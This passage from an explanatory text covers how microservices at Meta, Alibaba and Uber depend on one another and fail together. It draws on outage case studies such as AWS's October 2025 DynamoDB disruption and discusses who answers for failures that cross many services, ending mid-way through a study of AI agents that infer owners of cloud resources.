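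The figure of 18,500 is therefore partly a counting artefact. When the researchers excluded the platform's models and a scheduler for training jobs, 7,400 services remained. The high turnover was largely an artefact too. Of the excluded services, 54% disappeared within a week, compared with 7.7% of the ordinary ones, and 40% of the ordinary services lasted all 22 months. A payment service at Meta was probably much less likely to disappear than the 89.7% figure implies.

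Names can also make a system look smaller and simpler than it is. The scheduler for training jobs appeared as one service with over 270,000 instances, although it ran jobs for many purposes. Another service, which was older than Meta's microservices, offered 11,359 operations, while the typical service offered one. Huye and colleagues found no systematic way to identify every service with a misleading name.

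In a more extreme example, Alibaba's records include 166 million identifiers for the functions that customers and staff use, such as searching for a product. Over 95% appeared only once. Winchester and colleagues grouped identifiers that triggered calls to the same services, which left about 1.2 million potentially distinct functions.

Each name on Meta's platform still stood for a separate model that somebody had put there for a purpose and that could make its own mistakes. A model that returns predictions to other programs counts as an AI service, so Meta was already running about 11,000 AI services in 2022, under names that suited the scheduler but from which a human reader could learn almost nothing. An @Scale article (2025) mentioned updates to 20,000 models at Meta, though this is a different measure from a count of service names.

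These models resemble AI services more closely than ordinary payment or delivery programs do, but the comparison is imperfect because a model that only ranks posts lacks the broad abilities of a component built on a large language model.

### Following a request through the system

To see what services do together, engineers need traces as well as a list of the services, and traces take up much more space. Meta's 22-month history of its services took up 17 megabytes, while one month of traces took up 13.1 petabytes, roughly 770 million times as much.

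Meta therefore traces only some requests. For one group of requests about advertising, it recorded one in 10,000. Individual services can also limit how much they record, and some lack the code needed to take part in a trace. Huye and colleagues examined 6.5 million traces from a single day and found that many ended early, with a record that one service had called another but no record from the service it called.

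Deeper paths ended in a gap more often. Among requests to rank items such as posts, 80% of the paths that reached the third level did so. A gap at a database usually matters little, because databases seldom call anything else, but the researchers could not identify any of these gaps as database calls. Most ranking traces were too short to be affected, so the losses fell mainly on the longer paths, where an engineer looking for a fault has the most services to check.

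Alibaba published two large sets of traces, from 2021 and 2022, that allow a closer look at what goes wrong. Researchers use them widely, and Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024) checked their accuracy in *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets*. Each call in a trace has a number showing its place in the sequence. In the kettle shop, an order might produce call 0.1 to the stock service and call 0.2 to the payment service. If the payment service then called a fraud checker, that call would be 0.2.1, and the fraud checker's call to its database would be 0.2.1.1.

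An investigator can use these numbers to detect missing records. If the trace contains 0.2 and 0.2.1.1 but not 0.2.1, the record of the call to the fraud checker is missing. However, if a service gives two calls the same number, the investigator may see that one of them led to a further call but be unable to tell which.

The researchers found that 99.48% of the 2021 traces and 85.77% of the 2022 traces were missing at least one record. The most common flaw was that a call that both the sender and the receiver should have recorded had only one of the two records, which is enough to reconstruct the path. The share of traces that showed the complete path without repair is therefore a more useful measure. It was 58% in 2021 and 86% in 2022. The researchers then wrote a program called Casper that fills gaps with information from the surrounding records, which raised those figures to 84% and 98.6%.

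These results concern the published files. Winchester and colleagues think some of the gaps may come from how Alibaba prepared the data for release, so the company's own engineers may have had better records. An outside investigator would have to work with the flawed published files.

Casper works because Alibaba's numbering repeats some information. Many other tracing systems lack this redundancy, and inferring missing calls from similar traces is unreliable. Huye points out that overloaded systems may drop records, so the missing calls may be the ones that were behaving unusually. In an hour of Alibaba's 2022 traces, 39% of all calls came from services that varied too much in which other services they called to infer a missing call reliably. Rare routes can also differ considerably from common ones. Where one route through Alibaba's system was dominant, Winchester and colleagues found that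 35% of the alternatives shared less than half of their calls with it.

Even a complete trace can miss some of the ways services affect each other. Alibaba ran an average of 15 service instances on each machine, and one instance can slow down another by using too much of the machine's capacity. A trace is a record of messages, so it would not connect the two instances if they never exchanged one.

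### Too many to count or too many to govern

Meta could count its services because its logs listed them every day. But governing them also requires someone to know what each service is for, who is responsible for it, whether it works and what would happen if it were switched off. The difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of services, since Uber struggled with ownership when it had about 2,200, far fewer than Meta or Alibaba.

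Instagram had trouble both counting its models and governing them. Its product teams kept separate lists of the models they were running, or no list at all. When a model malfunctioned, the engineer on duty had to ask its owner what it did and how much it mattered. The engineer could switch off an experimental model and send its users back to the main model, but could not switch off the main model itself. Meta says this process depended on reaching one person, who might be unavailable or needed for several failures at once.

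Instagram then built a registry that records the purpose and importance of each model. An engineer can tell from one entry's name, "ig_stories_tray_mtml", that the model belongs to Instagram, ranks items in the main row of Stories and predicts several actions at once. The software that launches a model also updates its entry, so developers don't have to remember to do it.

Other changes gave teams a reason to consider the total. Each team received a fixed share of computing capacity. A team that wanted extra monitoring for a model had to show that the model contributed to an important business goal and keep someone on call at all hours to deal with problems.

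The registry still could not show whether a model's predictions were accurate. A ranking model can answer every request promptly and still fill a golfer's feed with cooking videos. Instagram therefore adopted two measures of accuracy. The first, calibration, divides the predicted click rate by the actual rate, so a perfect score is 1. A model could score well on this by predicting the average rate for everyone, which would be useless for ranking. The second, normalised entropy, detects this by dividing the model's average error by the error from always predicting the average, so a score below 1 means the model does better than that. Instagram counts a model as stable only if all its predictions stay within their expected ranges on both measures.

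Meta reports that teams found and fixed problems they had missed, although it doesn't say how many. The stability measure makes it practical to watch 1,000 models for one kind of failure. It was not designed to detect when every model predicts accurately but the models together produce a feed that nobody would have chosen.

The new tools also cut the time to launch a model from days to hours, and Instagram went from a few launches a week to more than ten. Better record-keeping helped the company govern the models it had, but it also removed one of the few things that had kept their number from growing faster.

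## How do separate software services come to depend on one another?

A trace can show which services exchange messages, but not how much harm one could do to another. An order service may call a payment service thousands of times a day and be barely affected when developers rewrite the payment service. Two other services may never exchange a message and still fail at the same time. How much one service can harm another depends largely on where developers drew the boundaries between services and on what crosses those boundaries unplanned.

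### Boundaries that hide a decision

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes a list of titles and repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end until every word has come first. It then sorts all the resulting versions alphabetically, so a reader can find "Electric Kettle Repair" under E, K or R.

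The obvious design gives each processing step its own module (a part that a programmer can work on separately). One module reads the titles, another makes the shifted versions, another sorts them and another prints them. All of them work directly on the text in the computer's memory, so every programmer has to know exactly how it is arranged there. In the second design, only the module that stores the text works on it directly, and the others have to call that module to get, for example, the third letter of the second word of the fifth title.

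Both designs work. Parnas then listed decisions that programmers might later reverse, such as packing several characters into each unit of storage to save memory. Changing that decision affects every module in the first design but only the storage module in the second. Parnas concluded that it is "almost always incorrect" to divide a program by starting from a flowchart of its steps. He recommended that designers instead list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and give each module one of them to hide from the rest.

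The kettle shop's services follow the steps of an order, but this can still be a good way to divide the system if each service also hides a decision. The payment service hides the shop's choice of card company, so the shop can switch companies without changing the other services. No service hides the decision to quote all prices in pounds, so if the shop starts selling in euros, the order, payment and delivery teams will all have to change their services. Designers have to guess which decisions will change, and some of their guesses will be wrong.

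Parnas was mainly concerned with how hard a program is to change. Hiding a decision does much less to contain a failure while the program is running. The order program can be written without knowledge of how the payment service works, but it still has to wait when the payment service is slow.

### Shared data and undocumented behaviour

Developers can quickly bypass the boundary between two services by having one read the other's data directly. Suppose the shop's gift-wrap service needs to know which orders are presents. Its developers could ask the order team for a new interface, or they could search the customers' notes in the order database for the word "birthday". If they search the notes and the order team later moves them to another table, gift-wrapping stops. The order team would have no warning, because the two services never call each other and a map of calls would show no connection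 between them.

A service that can write to shared data can do more damage. In November 2026, services at a backup site for Workday, which handles payroll and staff records for other companies, unexpectedly wrote to the live databases. This left the data inconsistent, according to *Incidents in the news*, a software engineer's list of that week's outages (Hochstein, 2026).

Even if a team closes its database to everyone else, callers may depend on behaviour that the team never promised. Engineers call this Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright, who worked on large-scale code changes at Google. Once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its documentation says. For example, the stock service might list kettle colours alphabetically, and the web team might show the first colour, black, on the front page. If the stock team then speeds up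 its search and the new order puts white first, the front page will show a white kettle, even though the stock service still behaves as documented.

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) collects real cases of this from open-source programs that handle large amounts of data. Spark, which runs calculations, can read messages from Kafka, which numbers them. Spark's code assumed that each number was one higher than the last, which is not always true. Spark also reads files from a storage system called HDFS, and Spark's code checked that a file's size was not negative. HDFS gave compressed files a size of -1, so jobs that used them failed. Spark's developers fixed this by changing the check to accept -1, but other programs that read from HDFS could still fail in the same way.

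Hyrum's law implies that a service becomes harder to change as it gains callers. Meta's credentials service has thousands of callers, so its owners can probably change very little about it without breaking something.

### Shared infrastructure and joint releases

The stock and delivery services may have different developers and databases but run on the same network and use the same login system. If the login system fails, both services fail, however carefully their teams designed the interface between them.

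Microsoft's email, chat and document services failed together on 12 November 2026. Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that carry traffic for Exchange Online, its email service. The defect existed only in the configuration Exchange Online used. It caused the outage when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat program Teams had shifted to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect. Few Teams users could have known that the program depended on email servers. Customers had trouble for almost 24 hours, according to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

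Software that enforces rules for many services is another shared dependency. In May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, which checks requests against customers' usage limits. In a report quoted in TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*, Google admitted that the new code lacked proper error handling and that engineers had no switch to control its rollout. The resulting outage in June affected Gmail, Google Drive and outside companies such as Spotify. Failures can also spread upwards through several layers. In a regional incident that Google Cloud describes, network congestion slowed two core services, and the delays caused errors in storage, access control and other products that relied on them. Components that share a base model have a different kind of common dependency.

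Shared code can force teams to change their services together. Suppose the order, payment and delivery services each include a copy of the same code for checking addresses. When the shop expands to Ireland, its developers update the code to accept Irish postcodes. If the order team releases the new version first, the order service will accept addresses that the delivery service rejects. The teams can avoid this by releasing on the same night, but services that must be released together form a distributed monolith. If each of five teams has a 90% chance of being ready on a given Friday, independently of the others, all five will be ready on only 59% of Fridays (0.9⁵).

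They could instead let the delivery service accept both kinds of postcode before the order program sends any Irish ones. The teams can then release independently again, but somebody has to work out the right sequence, and the delivery team has to do work that only the order team needs this week.

### Loops that outlast their cause

Some failures, which engineers call metastable, continue after the original fault is gone because the system's response to the fault keeps the system overloaded. The system can run indefinitely in its normal state, but a large enough shock moves it into an overloaded state that also sustains itself.

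Suppose the payment service can handle 100 requests a second and normally gets 80. The order program resends a request once if it gets no reply within five seconds. If the payment service stops for 30 seconds, at least 2,400 requests are waiting when it restarts, so a new one will wait at least 24 seconds. The order program therefore sends every new request twice. The payment service now receives 160 requests a second, and its queue grows by 60 a second even though nothing is wrong with it any more.

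Without the resending, the payment service would have used its spare capacity of 20 requests a second to clear 2,400 requests in two minutes. With the resending, the shop can recover only if new orders fall below 50 a second (100 ÷ 2), or if someone empties the queue or stops the resending. A shop that normally took 45 orders a second would have recovered by itself. Running close to full capacity saves money on ordinary days but makes this kind of failure much more likely.

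Tang and colleagues found something similar between two open-source systems. Flink, which processes streams of data, requests computing capacity from a program named YARN in units called containers. Flink's code relied on YARN supplying them within half a second. When a large request took longer, Flink requested all the outstanding containers again, plus more. The repeated requests overloaded YARN and totaled thousands of containers for a job that needed a few hundred at most.

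Loops can also pass through the systems that monitor a service's health. Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *CSnake*, describe one at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in July 2024:

1. During a routine upgrade, a management program restarted some servers and moved their pieces of data to others.
2. A hidden bug led it to put all the rarely used pieces on a small number of servers.
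3. Each server's status report listed every piece it held, so these servers sent enormous reports, which arrived late.
4. The management program treated the late reports as a sign that the servers were unhealthy, removed them, and moved their data to other servers.
5. Those servers then sent enormous reports as well.

The checks meant to protect the system kept removing working servers. Each step needed its own condition, so an ordinary test was unlikely to trigger the whole loop. Qian and colleagues built a tool that looks for the steps separately. It causes one fault during an existing test and records which other faults follow. If fault A leads to fault B in one test, and B leads to A in another, the tool checks whether both could happen under compatible conditions. If so, it reports a possible loop.

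The tool found 15 previously unknown bugs of this kind in five widely used systems. Developers had confirmed five and fixed two. The results call for some caution because few bugs are confirmed and the tool infers each loop from separate tests, checking only approximately whether its steps could occur together. But HBase, one of the five systems, had no single test that met all the conditions for a loop the tool found there, so passing every existing test would not have ruled out that loop.

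### Failures between systems that work

Tang and colleagues tried to measure how often the interaction between systems is itself the root cause of a failure. They count a failure only when two independently maintained systems each behave correctly by their own specification but disagree about something that passes between them. They exclude what they call dependency failures, where one system goes down and the other cannot handle the outage, and cases where two systems compete for the same hardware.

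They first read 55 public reports of cloud incidents: 20 recent ones each from Google and Microsoft, and all 15 for which AWS had published a full summary. Interaction failures caused 11 of the incidents, or 20%. Those 11 lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services. Only four of the 11 reports mentioned a change to the code involved in the interaction.

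One of the 11 began with an incorrect report of how much computing capacity a service was using. Google's User ID Service keeps an identifier for every account and is used when people sign in. In October 2020, Google was moving it to a new quota system, software that decides how much computing capacity each service may use. Engineers registered the service with the new system but left parts of the old one running, and those parts reported that the service's usage was zero.

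For weeks this had no effect, because Google had allowed a grace period before enforcing the limits. The grace period expired on 14 December, according to IT World Canada. Automated software then cut the quota of a service that Google's users worldwide depended on. Google had safety checks against unintended cuts, but they did not cover the case where a single service reported no load. Gmail, Calendar, YouTube and other products failed for 47 minutes, SecurityWeek reported.

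Tang and colleagues say the zero came from a monitor that Google had deregistered, and that the quota system wrongly treated the monitor's output as the service's expected load. A zero can mean that a monitor found no activity, or that the monitor is no longer connected to anything. Software that receives only the number can't distinguish between the two. A person looking at the figures would probably have questioned a reading that implied nobody was using Google accounts.

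It is debatable whether both sides worked as specified. Google wrote in its report, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2020), that the leftover parts "incorrectly reported" the usage, which makes the incident sound partly like an ordinary fault in one component. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to use their judgement because public reports give so little detail.

Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies, had a similar failure in February 2026. A clean-up job was supposed to remove unused blocks of internet addresses, but it treated an empty value as an instruction to remove them all. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks before engineers reversed the change, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

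The 20% figure applies only to the 55 reports, not to cloud failures in general. Even if the reports were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 32%, and they were far from random. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when a failure has broad and significant effects on customers, and many companies publish less. Hochstein listed nine outages and could find no public report from Workday, and nothing directly from United Airlines, Apple or Marriott. Interaction failures may be over-represented among published incidents if they tend to spread further than others, or under-represented because readers can't recognise them in vague reports.

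Tang and colleagues also studied the public fault records of seven open-source systems that companies often run together, including Spark, Flink, Kafka and HDFS. They selected 1,428 serious, resolved problems whose titles or summaries named at least two of the systems, and read a random sample of 360. Of these, 120 were interaction failures, in which the systems worked individually but not together, and 26 were dependency failures, in which one system failed and another could not handle it. Interaction failures were thus more than four times as common in the sample, but the real ratio could be lower because operators may often deal with simple breakdowns themselves without reporting them to the software's developers.

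Of the 120 failures, 51% involved data passed between systems, 32% involved settings or monitoring, and 17% involved tasks such as scheduling and allocating capacity. In 18 of the 30 failures caused by settings, the software silently ignored or overrode a setting it should have used. More than half of the data failures involved tables, and none involved simple name-value pairs. Simple interfaces leave fewer ways for two systems to be incompatible, but many jobs need complicated ones.

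Of the 120 failures, 89 (74%) showed up as crashes, hangs, or jobs that failed or never started. This is fairly good for oversight, because people notice a crash. The more worrying failures include eight that made the systems harder to monitor, for example when Spark reported success for jobs that had failed under YARN, and three that gave wrong results. Silent failures are also less likely to reach a fault record, so the true share of crashes is probably below 74%. Crashes are still a concern because all seven systems had extensive protection, such as spare copies and automatic restarts, but only for each system separately. A restart doesn't help when the restarted program makes the same wrong assumption about the other system.

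Developers had merged fixes for 115 of the failures. In 40% of these, they added a check or better error handling without changing the interaction itself, as Spark's developers did with the file size of -1. The developers of the calling system made all but one of the fixes, partly because a change to the system being called could break its other users. Of the 115 fixes, 68 were in "connectors", modules that deal only with another system and make up less than 5% of the code.

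That suggests testing the connections between systems, but only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check that parts work together, involved another system it depends on. Tang and colleagues wrote 422 test values through various interfaces of Spark and Hive, a system for storing tables, and compared what came back. They found 15 discrepancies. In one, a number with too many digits caused an error through one interface and became a blank through another. They reported 13 of the 15, and developers acknowledged nine, two of them as bugs. Developers said users could avoid some discrepancies by changing their settings, but one part of Spark has more than 350 settings.

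These seven systems are large programs from separate projects, not microservices within one company. A company can order two of its teams to agree, whereas Spark's developers have no such authority over Hive's. But a company with thousands of services has many more pairs of services that could conflict. In the conference talk *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, Xu and Sun (2024), one of whom worked on the study, argue that microservices make each part smaller and simpler but make the interactions more complex and varied.

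### What microservice developers report

For *Microservices Anti-Patterns* (2019), Taibi, Lenarduzzi and Pahl interviewed 27 practitioners, each from a different organisation, at two industry events in 2018. They asked about anti-patterns, which are common practices that tend to cause trouble. The practitioners first described their own bad practices, then answered questions about a list from earlier work, and rated the harm of each practice from 0 to 10.

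| Practice | Practitioners who reported it | Median harm |
|---|---|---|
| Each service keeps its own logs, with no central record | 63% | 6 |
| Boundaries in the wrong places | 56% | 8 |
| Network addresses of other services written into the code | 37% | 8 |
| Several services share a database | 37% | about 6 |
| Several services share a code library | 30% | 4 |
| Services call each other in a circle | 19% | 7 |
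| More services than the job needs | 15% | 3 |

Badly placed boundaries were common and ranked near the top for harm. The usual example is a system split into one service for screens, one for business rules and one for data, so that almost any new feature requires changes to all three. Parnas had warned about much the same mistake 47 years earlier. Having too many services ranked near the bottom, which suggests that practitioners minded dependence between services more than their number. But most of them probably worked at a much smaller scale than Meta. Some said they could manage about 50 interconnected services without a gateway (a common entry point for callers) but ran into trouble above that.

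Only the order of the harm ratings is meaningful, because one respondent may give an 8 where another would give a 5. People who attend software architecture conferences are also likely to notice architectural problems. With 27 respondents, the difference between 37% and 30% is two people.

In *Understanding the Issues, Their Causes and Solutions in Microservices Systems*, Waseem, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,222 issues from 15 open-source microservices projects and analyzed the 2,641 that had a clear problem and a solution they could study. They also interviewed 15 practitioners and surveyed 150 more in 42 countries. The most common category of issue was technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that make later work harder, followed by problems with building and releasing software and then problems with handling errors. Service execution and communication was also a leading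 category, but it ranked below these three.

General programming errors were the most often reported cause of issues, ahead of missing features and of invalid configuration and communication. Many problems in a system of services are therefore ordinary mistakes that could also happen in a monolith, and a narrow service may make them easier to find. However, fault records from open-source projects probably miss much of what goes wrong between services in a large company. More than 40% of the issues in the original pool came from Spinnaker, a tool for releasing software, and several of the other projects are teaching examples. The researchers also left out unresolved issues, which may include the hardest ones.

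### The AWS outage of October 2025

Several of these forms of dependence were involved when AWS services in northern Virginia failed on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the failure in unusual detail. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into the network addresses of machines that can answer.

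AWS had divided the job of updating these addresses between two components so that a failure would be less likely to stop it. A Planner regularly produced new plans listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three Enactors in separate locations applied the plans independently, so the others could continue if one failed. Before starting to apply a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use.

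That night, one Enactor was unusually slow in applying an old plan. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many new plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them and started a clean-up that deleted plans much older than its own. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one, relying on a check that had been correct when it ran but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use.

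At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's main address stopped pointing to any machines. The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the records by hand. This failure doesn't meet Tang and colleagues' strict definition, because the Enactors were copies of one program in a system that a single company maintained. But the bug needed at least two Enactors, since one had to overwrite another's work. Running only one would have left AWS without a spare if it failed.

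Engineers had identified the DNS problem by 12:38 a.m. They restored some internal connections by 1:15, which also repaired tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. By 2:40, customers could reach DynamoDB again. If the missing addresses had been the only problem, the outage would have lasted less than three hours.

The outage continued because of EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. A management program holds a temporary claim, called a lease, on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since DynamoDB failed at midnight. Virtual computers already running carried on normally, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each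 timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The kettle shop's repeated payment requests created the same kind of loop.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

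New virtual computers could then start, but a second program had a backlog of network settings to send them, so many had no working connection. AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among machines, use health checks to decide which machines to keep in service. These checks failed for healthy machines whose settings had not arrived and passed once they did, so machines kept dropping out of service and coming back. The extra work slowed the health-checking system, and the delays led automatic software to take even more healthy capacity out of use. At 9:36 a.m., engineers stopped the worst of this by switching off the automatic response.

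The page where customers ask AWS for help failed in a different way. It had moved to another region as planned, and its designers had arranged for it to bypass a system that supplies account information if that system didn't respond. Instead, the system returned invalid information, which the designers hadn't prepared for, and the page locked out legitimate customers.

The main disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it began. The original fault accounted for about a fifth of that disruption. AWS took until the next morning to restore the last databases in another service, Redshift. It disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the bug, and promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks. It also said it would add recovery tests for EC2's management program to its existing scale tests.

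## Who answers when a failure crosses several software services?

Engineers can trace exactly how a failure passed from one service to another and still not know who should answer for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a similar difficulty in government the problem of many hands. He argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results.

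After a failure, people usually blame whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson argues that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He writes that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that people often then stop looking for anyone else responsible. Blaming only the organisation makes its members either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did.

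Thompson thinks investigators can find much individual fault if they describe the harm narrowly. For example, it may be much easier to say who skipped a usual safety precaution while drilling a well than who caused the oil spill. In the kettle shop, nobody decided to charge a customer twice, but one developer set the order program to resend a request after five seconds, and another released a payment service that could not recognise a repeated request. Each might say they didn't know what the other had done. But repeated requests are a very familiar pattern in software, and Thompson gives ignorance little weight as an excuse when a mistake follows a familiar pattern, because a competent official should expect such patterns and take precautions.

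Even after investigators have assigned all the blame they can, the harm an organisation did may be greater than its members' combined faults. If the shop charges 10,000 customers twice during a sale, the harm is serious, but a five-second limit is a reasonable choice and the missing check may be a small oversight.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, lists four levels at which it arises. First, a company that builds software may have nobody responsible for all the decisions about it. Second, different groups of engineers write different modules and take others from outside. Third, the finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable. Fourth, the fault may lie in the hardware, or where the hardware meets the code. Microservices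 mainly add to the problem at the second and third levels, because they increase the number of separate groups and the number of interdependent programs.

### Owning a part and answering for the result

Thompson separates responsibility, which comes from contributing to an outcome, from accountability, which means having to answer for it or face sanctions. Cooper and colleagues add that people always answer to what the political scientist Mark Bovens calls a forum, such as an oversight committee, which can question them and judge their explanations. Any arrangement for accountability must therefore settle who must answer, for what, to whom and in what circumstances.

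A register of service owners is much less useful for deciding who should answer. It identifies the payment team as responsible for the payment service, but the double charge arose between two services that each worked as specified. A service's owner has to maintain it, while whoever answers for the outcome has to explain what all the services did together, including those other people maintain.

Thompson proposes assigning this second duty in advance. After a failure, an organisation should separate individual mistakes from defects in its structure, then appoint overseers to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If the overseers neglect this duty and another failure follows, everyone will know whom to blame, however many people contributed. Thompson acknowledges that this means "creating more hands—but with more precisely defined responsibilities".

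The kettle shop could make one person answerable for every order from purchase to delivery. That person would need access to the records of all three services and the authority to make the teams change their services. Without those powers, the person would be blamed for double charges they couldn't prevent.

### How ownership blurred at Uber

Uber divided its software partly to make ownership clearer, and at first this seems to have worked. Uber explained in 2015 that it had started with one program because it offered one kind of car in one city. By about 2012 it had two main monoliths and was growing from tens of engineers to hundreds. According to *Introducing Domain-Oriented Microservice Architecture* (Gluck, 2020), a post on Uber's engineering blog, a single error in a monolith could bring down all of Uber. Releases were slow and risky, and engineers frequently had to undo them.

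After Uber divided its software into microservices, engineers could withdraw one faulty service while the rest kept running. Teams could release code at their own pace, and it became "much clearer who owned what code". Gluck writes that Uber could not have reached its later scale and quality without microservices.

Uber ran into trouble as it grew from hundreds of engineers to thousands and reached about 2,200 critical services. To find the root cause of one problem, engineers had to work through around 50 services across 12 teams. Gluck doesn't identify the problem or say how often an investigation grew this large, so we can't tell whether this was typical. But the example illustrates how a failure can be nobody's responsibility even when every service has an owner. Even with an accurate register of all 50 services, the investigators would have needed 12 teams to examine their own programs,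 and any gaps in the traces would have made it harder to know which team to ask first.

Ownership of services at Uber also weakened. A simple feature often meant changing several services, and one simple integration in 2018 involved ten points of contact. Each change required meetings, design work and code review with another team. Teams began writing code inside one another's services, altering one another's data models and releasing new versions on the owners' behalf. Some services also became distributed monoliths, meaning they had to be released together.

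Suppose the kettle shop's order team wants customers to be able to split a payment between two cards. The payment team is busy, so the order team writes the code, adds it to the payment service and releases it. If payments fail that night, the payment team has to repair code it has never read, and the order team isn't on call to help. The register would still correctly name the payment team as the service's owner, but that team would no longer know or control everything in it.

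In a post about its currency-conversion service, Uber describes a rule that required engineers to circulate a proposal before building a new service. The proposal covered the service's purpose, design and dependencies. Engineers who knew the area then reviewed it, partly to prevent two teams from building the same thing. Such a review can catch duplicates, but it can't control who edits the service later.

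### Uber's repair

Uber responded by grouping its services. Gluck reports that the company sorted its 2,200 services into 70 domains, each covering a related set of functions, such as fares or matching riders with drivers. Domains contain about 31 services on average, though some have only one.

Each domain has a gateway, a single entry point for outside callers. A team that wants a route from the map domain calls its gateway and doesn't need to know which services calculate the route. Uber also arranged its domains in five layers. The bottom layer provides storage and networking, the next provides functions that any Uber business could use, and the upper layers serve particular products and apps or connect them to the outside world. A domain may depend only on the layers below it. A domain's layer gives engineers a rough idea of how far its failure could spread, because more of the company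 depends on the lower layers.

Another change addressed the problem of teams editing one another's code. Before a driver can go online, several teams need to check different things, such as safety and legal compliance. If they all put their rules into one shared program, no team fully controls it. Under the new design, each team registers its own check, and the program that puts drivers online runs every check and blocks the driver if any fails. A team can change its own rule without touching anyone else's code, and if a check wrongly blocks drivers, engineers can see which team owns it.

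Grouping services into domains reduces the number of relationships that someone outside a domain has to consider. Among 2,200 services there are about 4.8 million possible pairs of caller and called service (2,200 × 2,199), but among 70 domains there are only 4,830 possible pairs (70 × 69). The services behind each gateway still call one another, so much of the complexity is now inside the domains, where fewer people have to deal with it.

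Uber had implemented about half of the domains by July 2020. One early user of the new design cut the time to prioritise and add a feature from three days to three hours. The time platforms needed to add a new feature fell by 25–50%, and their support costs often fell by a factor of about ten. Two of Uber's largest platform rewrites in the previous year took place behind gateways, so the hundreds of services that depended on those platforms did not have to change. This mattered because, by Uber's calculation, half of its microservices turned over every 18 months.

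These figures are Uber's own, and the post gives little detail about how the company measured them. It also describes the design as still young. The figures concern the speed and cost of building software. Gluck doesn't report whether a later investigation needed fewer than 12 teams, or whether anyone became answerable for a failure that crossed several domains. Domains don't always match Uber's organisation chart, so putting a service in a domain doesn't by itself determine which manager must explain what went wrong.

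### Why the recorded owner may be the wrong one

A company that starts with an accurate register of owners still has to keep correcting it. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook, now Meta, dealt with this. The paper defines an owner as a set of people who take responsibility for a piece of software or data. The set may be one engineer or an on-call rota, and it can differ by purpose, so the right person to review a change may not be the one to handle an emergency.

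Companies can detect a file with no owner fairly easily, and they usually have procedures for assigning one. A listed owner who is no longer suitable is harder to notice. People leave, change jobs within the company or move when managers reorganise their teams, while the file stays where it was. Facebook had many millions of files and thousands of possible owners. It recorded roughly 10,000 changes of owner in four months among about 100,000 scheduled data jobs of one type. Some of those changes came from its campaign to correct its records, so the total doesn't measure how fast ownership records go out of date on their own.

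Facebook built a system called Ownesty to suggest better owners. It starts with records of people's work, such as a log showing who administered a database, and with notes in the code that name a team. Simple rules can often narrow thousands of candidates to between three and 100. A machine-learning model, trained on earlier suggestions that people had accepted or rejected, then ranks the remaining candidates. Facebook favoured decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, because employees had to understand why the system had chosen them. They could accept or refuse the suggestion, and their answers became new training data.

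Ahlgren and colleagues give no figures for how often Ownesty was right, but they explain why a correct answer may not exist. The best candidate may have just left the company, or several people may be equally suitable. Ownership is also partly negotiated, unlike the question of whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, on which people generally agree. An employee may pass the job to a colleague or appeal to a manager.

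Inferring owners from activity could also misidentify them, because an engineer who fixes a fault in another team's file leaves the same kind of trace as someone who maintains it. This evidence would be least reliable where teams routinely edit each other's services, as at Uber, which is also where people would most need it to find the owner.

AI agents can now search a much wider range of records. In *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), who work for the company Sola Security, tested a system of such agents on 100 items that one organisation ran on Amazon's cloud, including databases, servers and security certificates. The organisation used none of the standard labels for owners and teams. Some agents first learned where it tended to leave clues about ownership. Others then investigated each item, for example by following a server's name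 to a work ticket, then to the code and the person who wrote it. If an automated program had created the item, the agents looked for the person whose work had triggered the program.

Nobody had a complete list of the true owners. The researchers therefore pooled the people named by their system and by a general-purpose AI agent that had received no guidance, and had another model check the evidence for each. Someone who builds, changes or runs an item normally counted as 1, someone who works on its surroundings as 0.5, and weaker connections as less. The two main measures were:

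weighted recall = weight of the confirmed people a system found ÷ weight of all confirmed people in the pool

weighted precision = weight of the confirmed people a system found ÷ (number of confirmed people it found + number of its suggestions that the check rejected)

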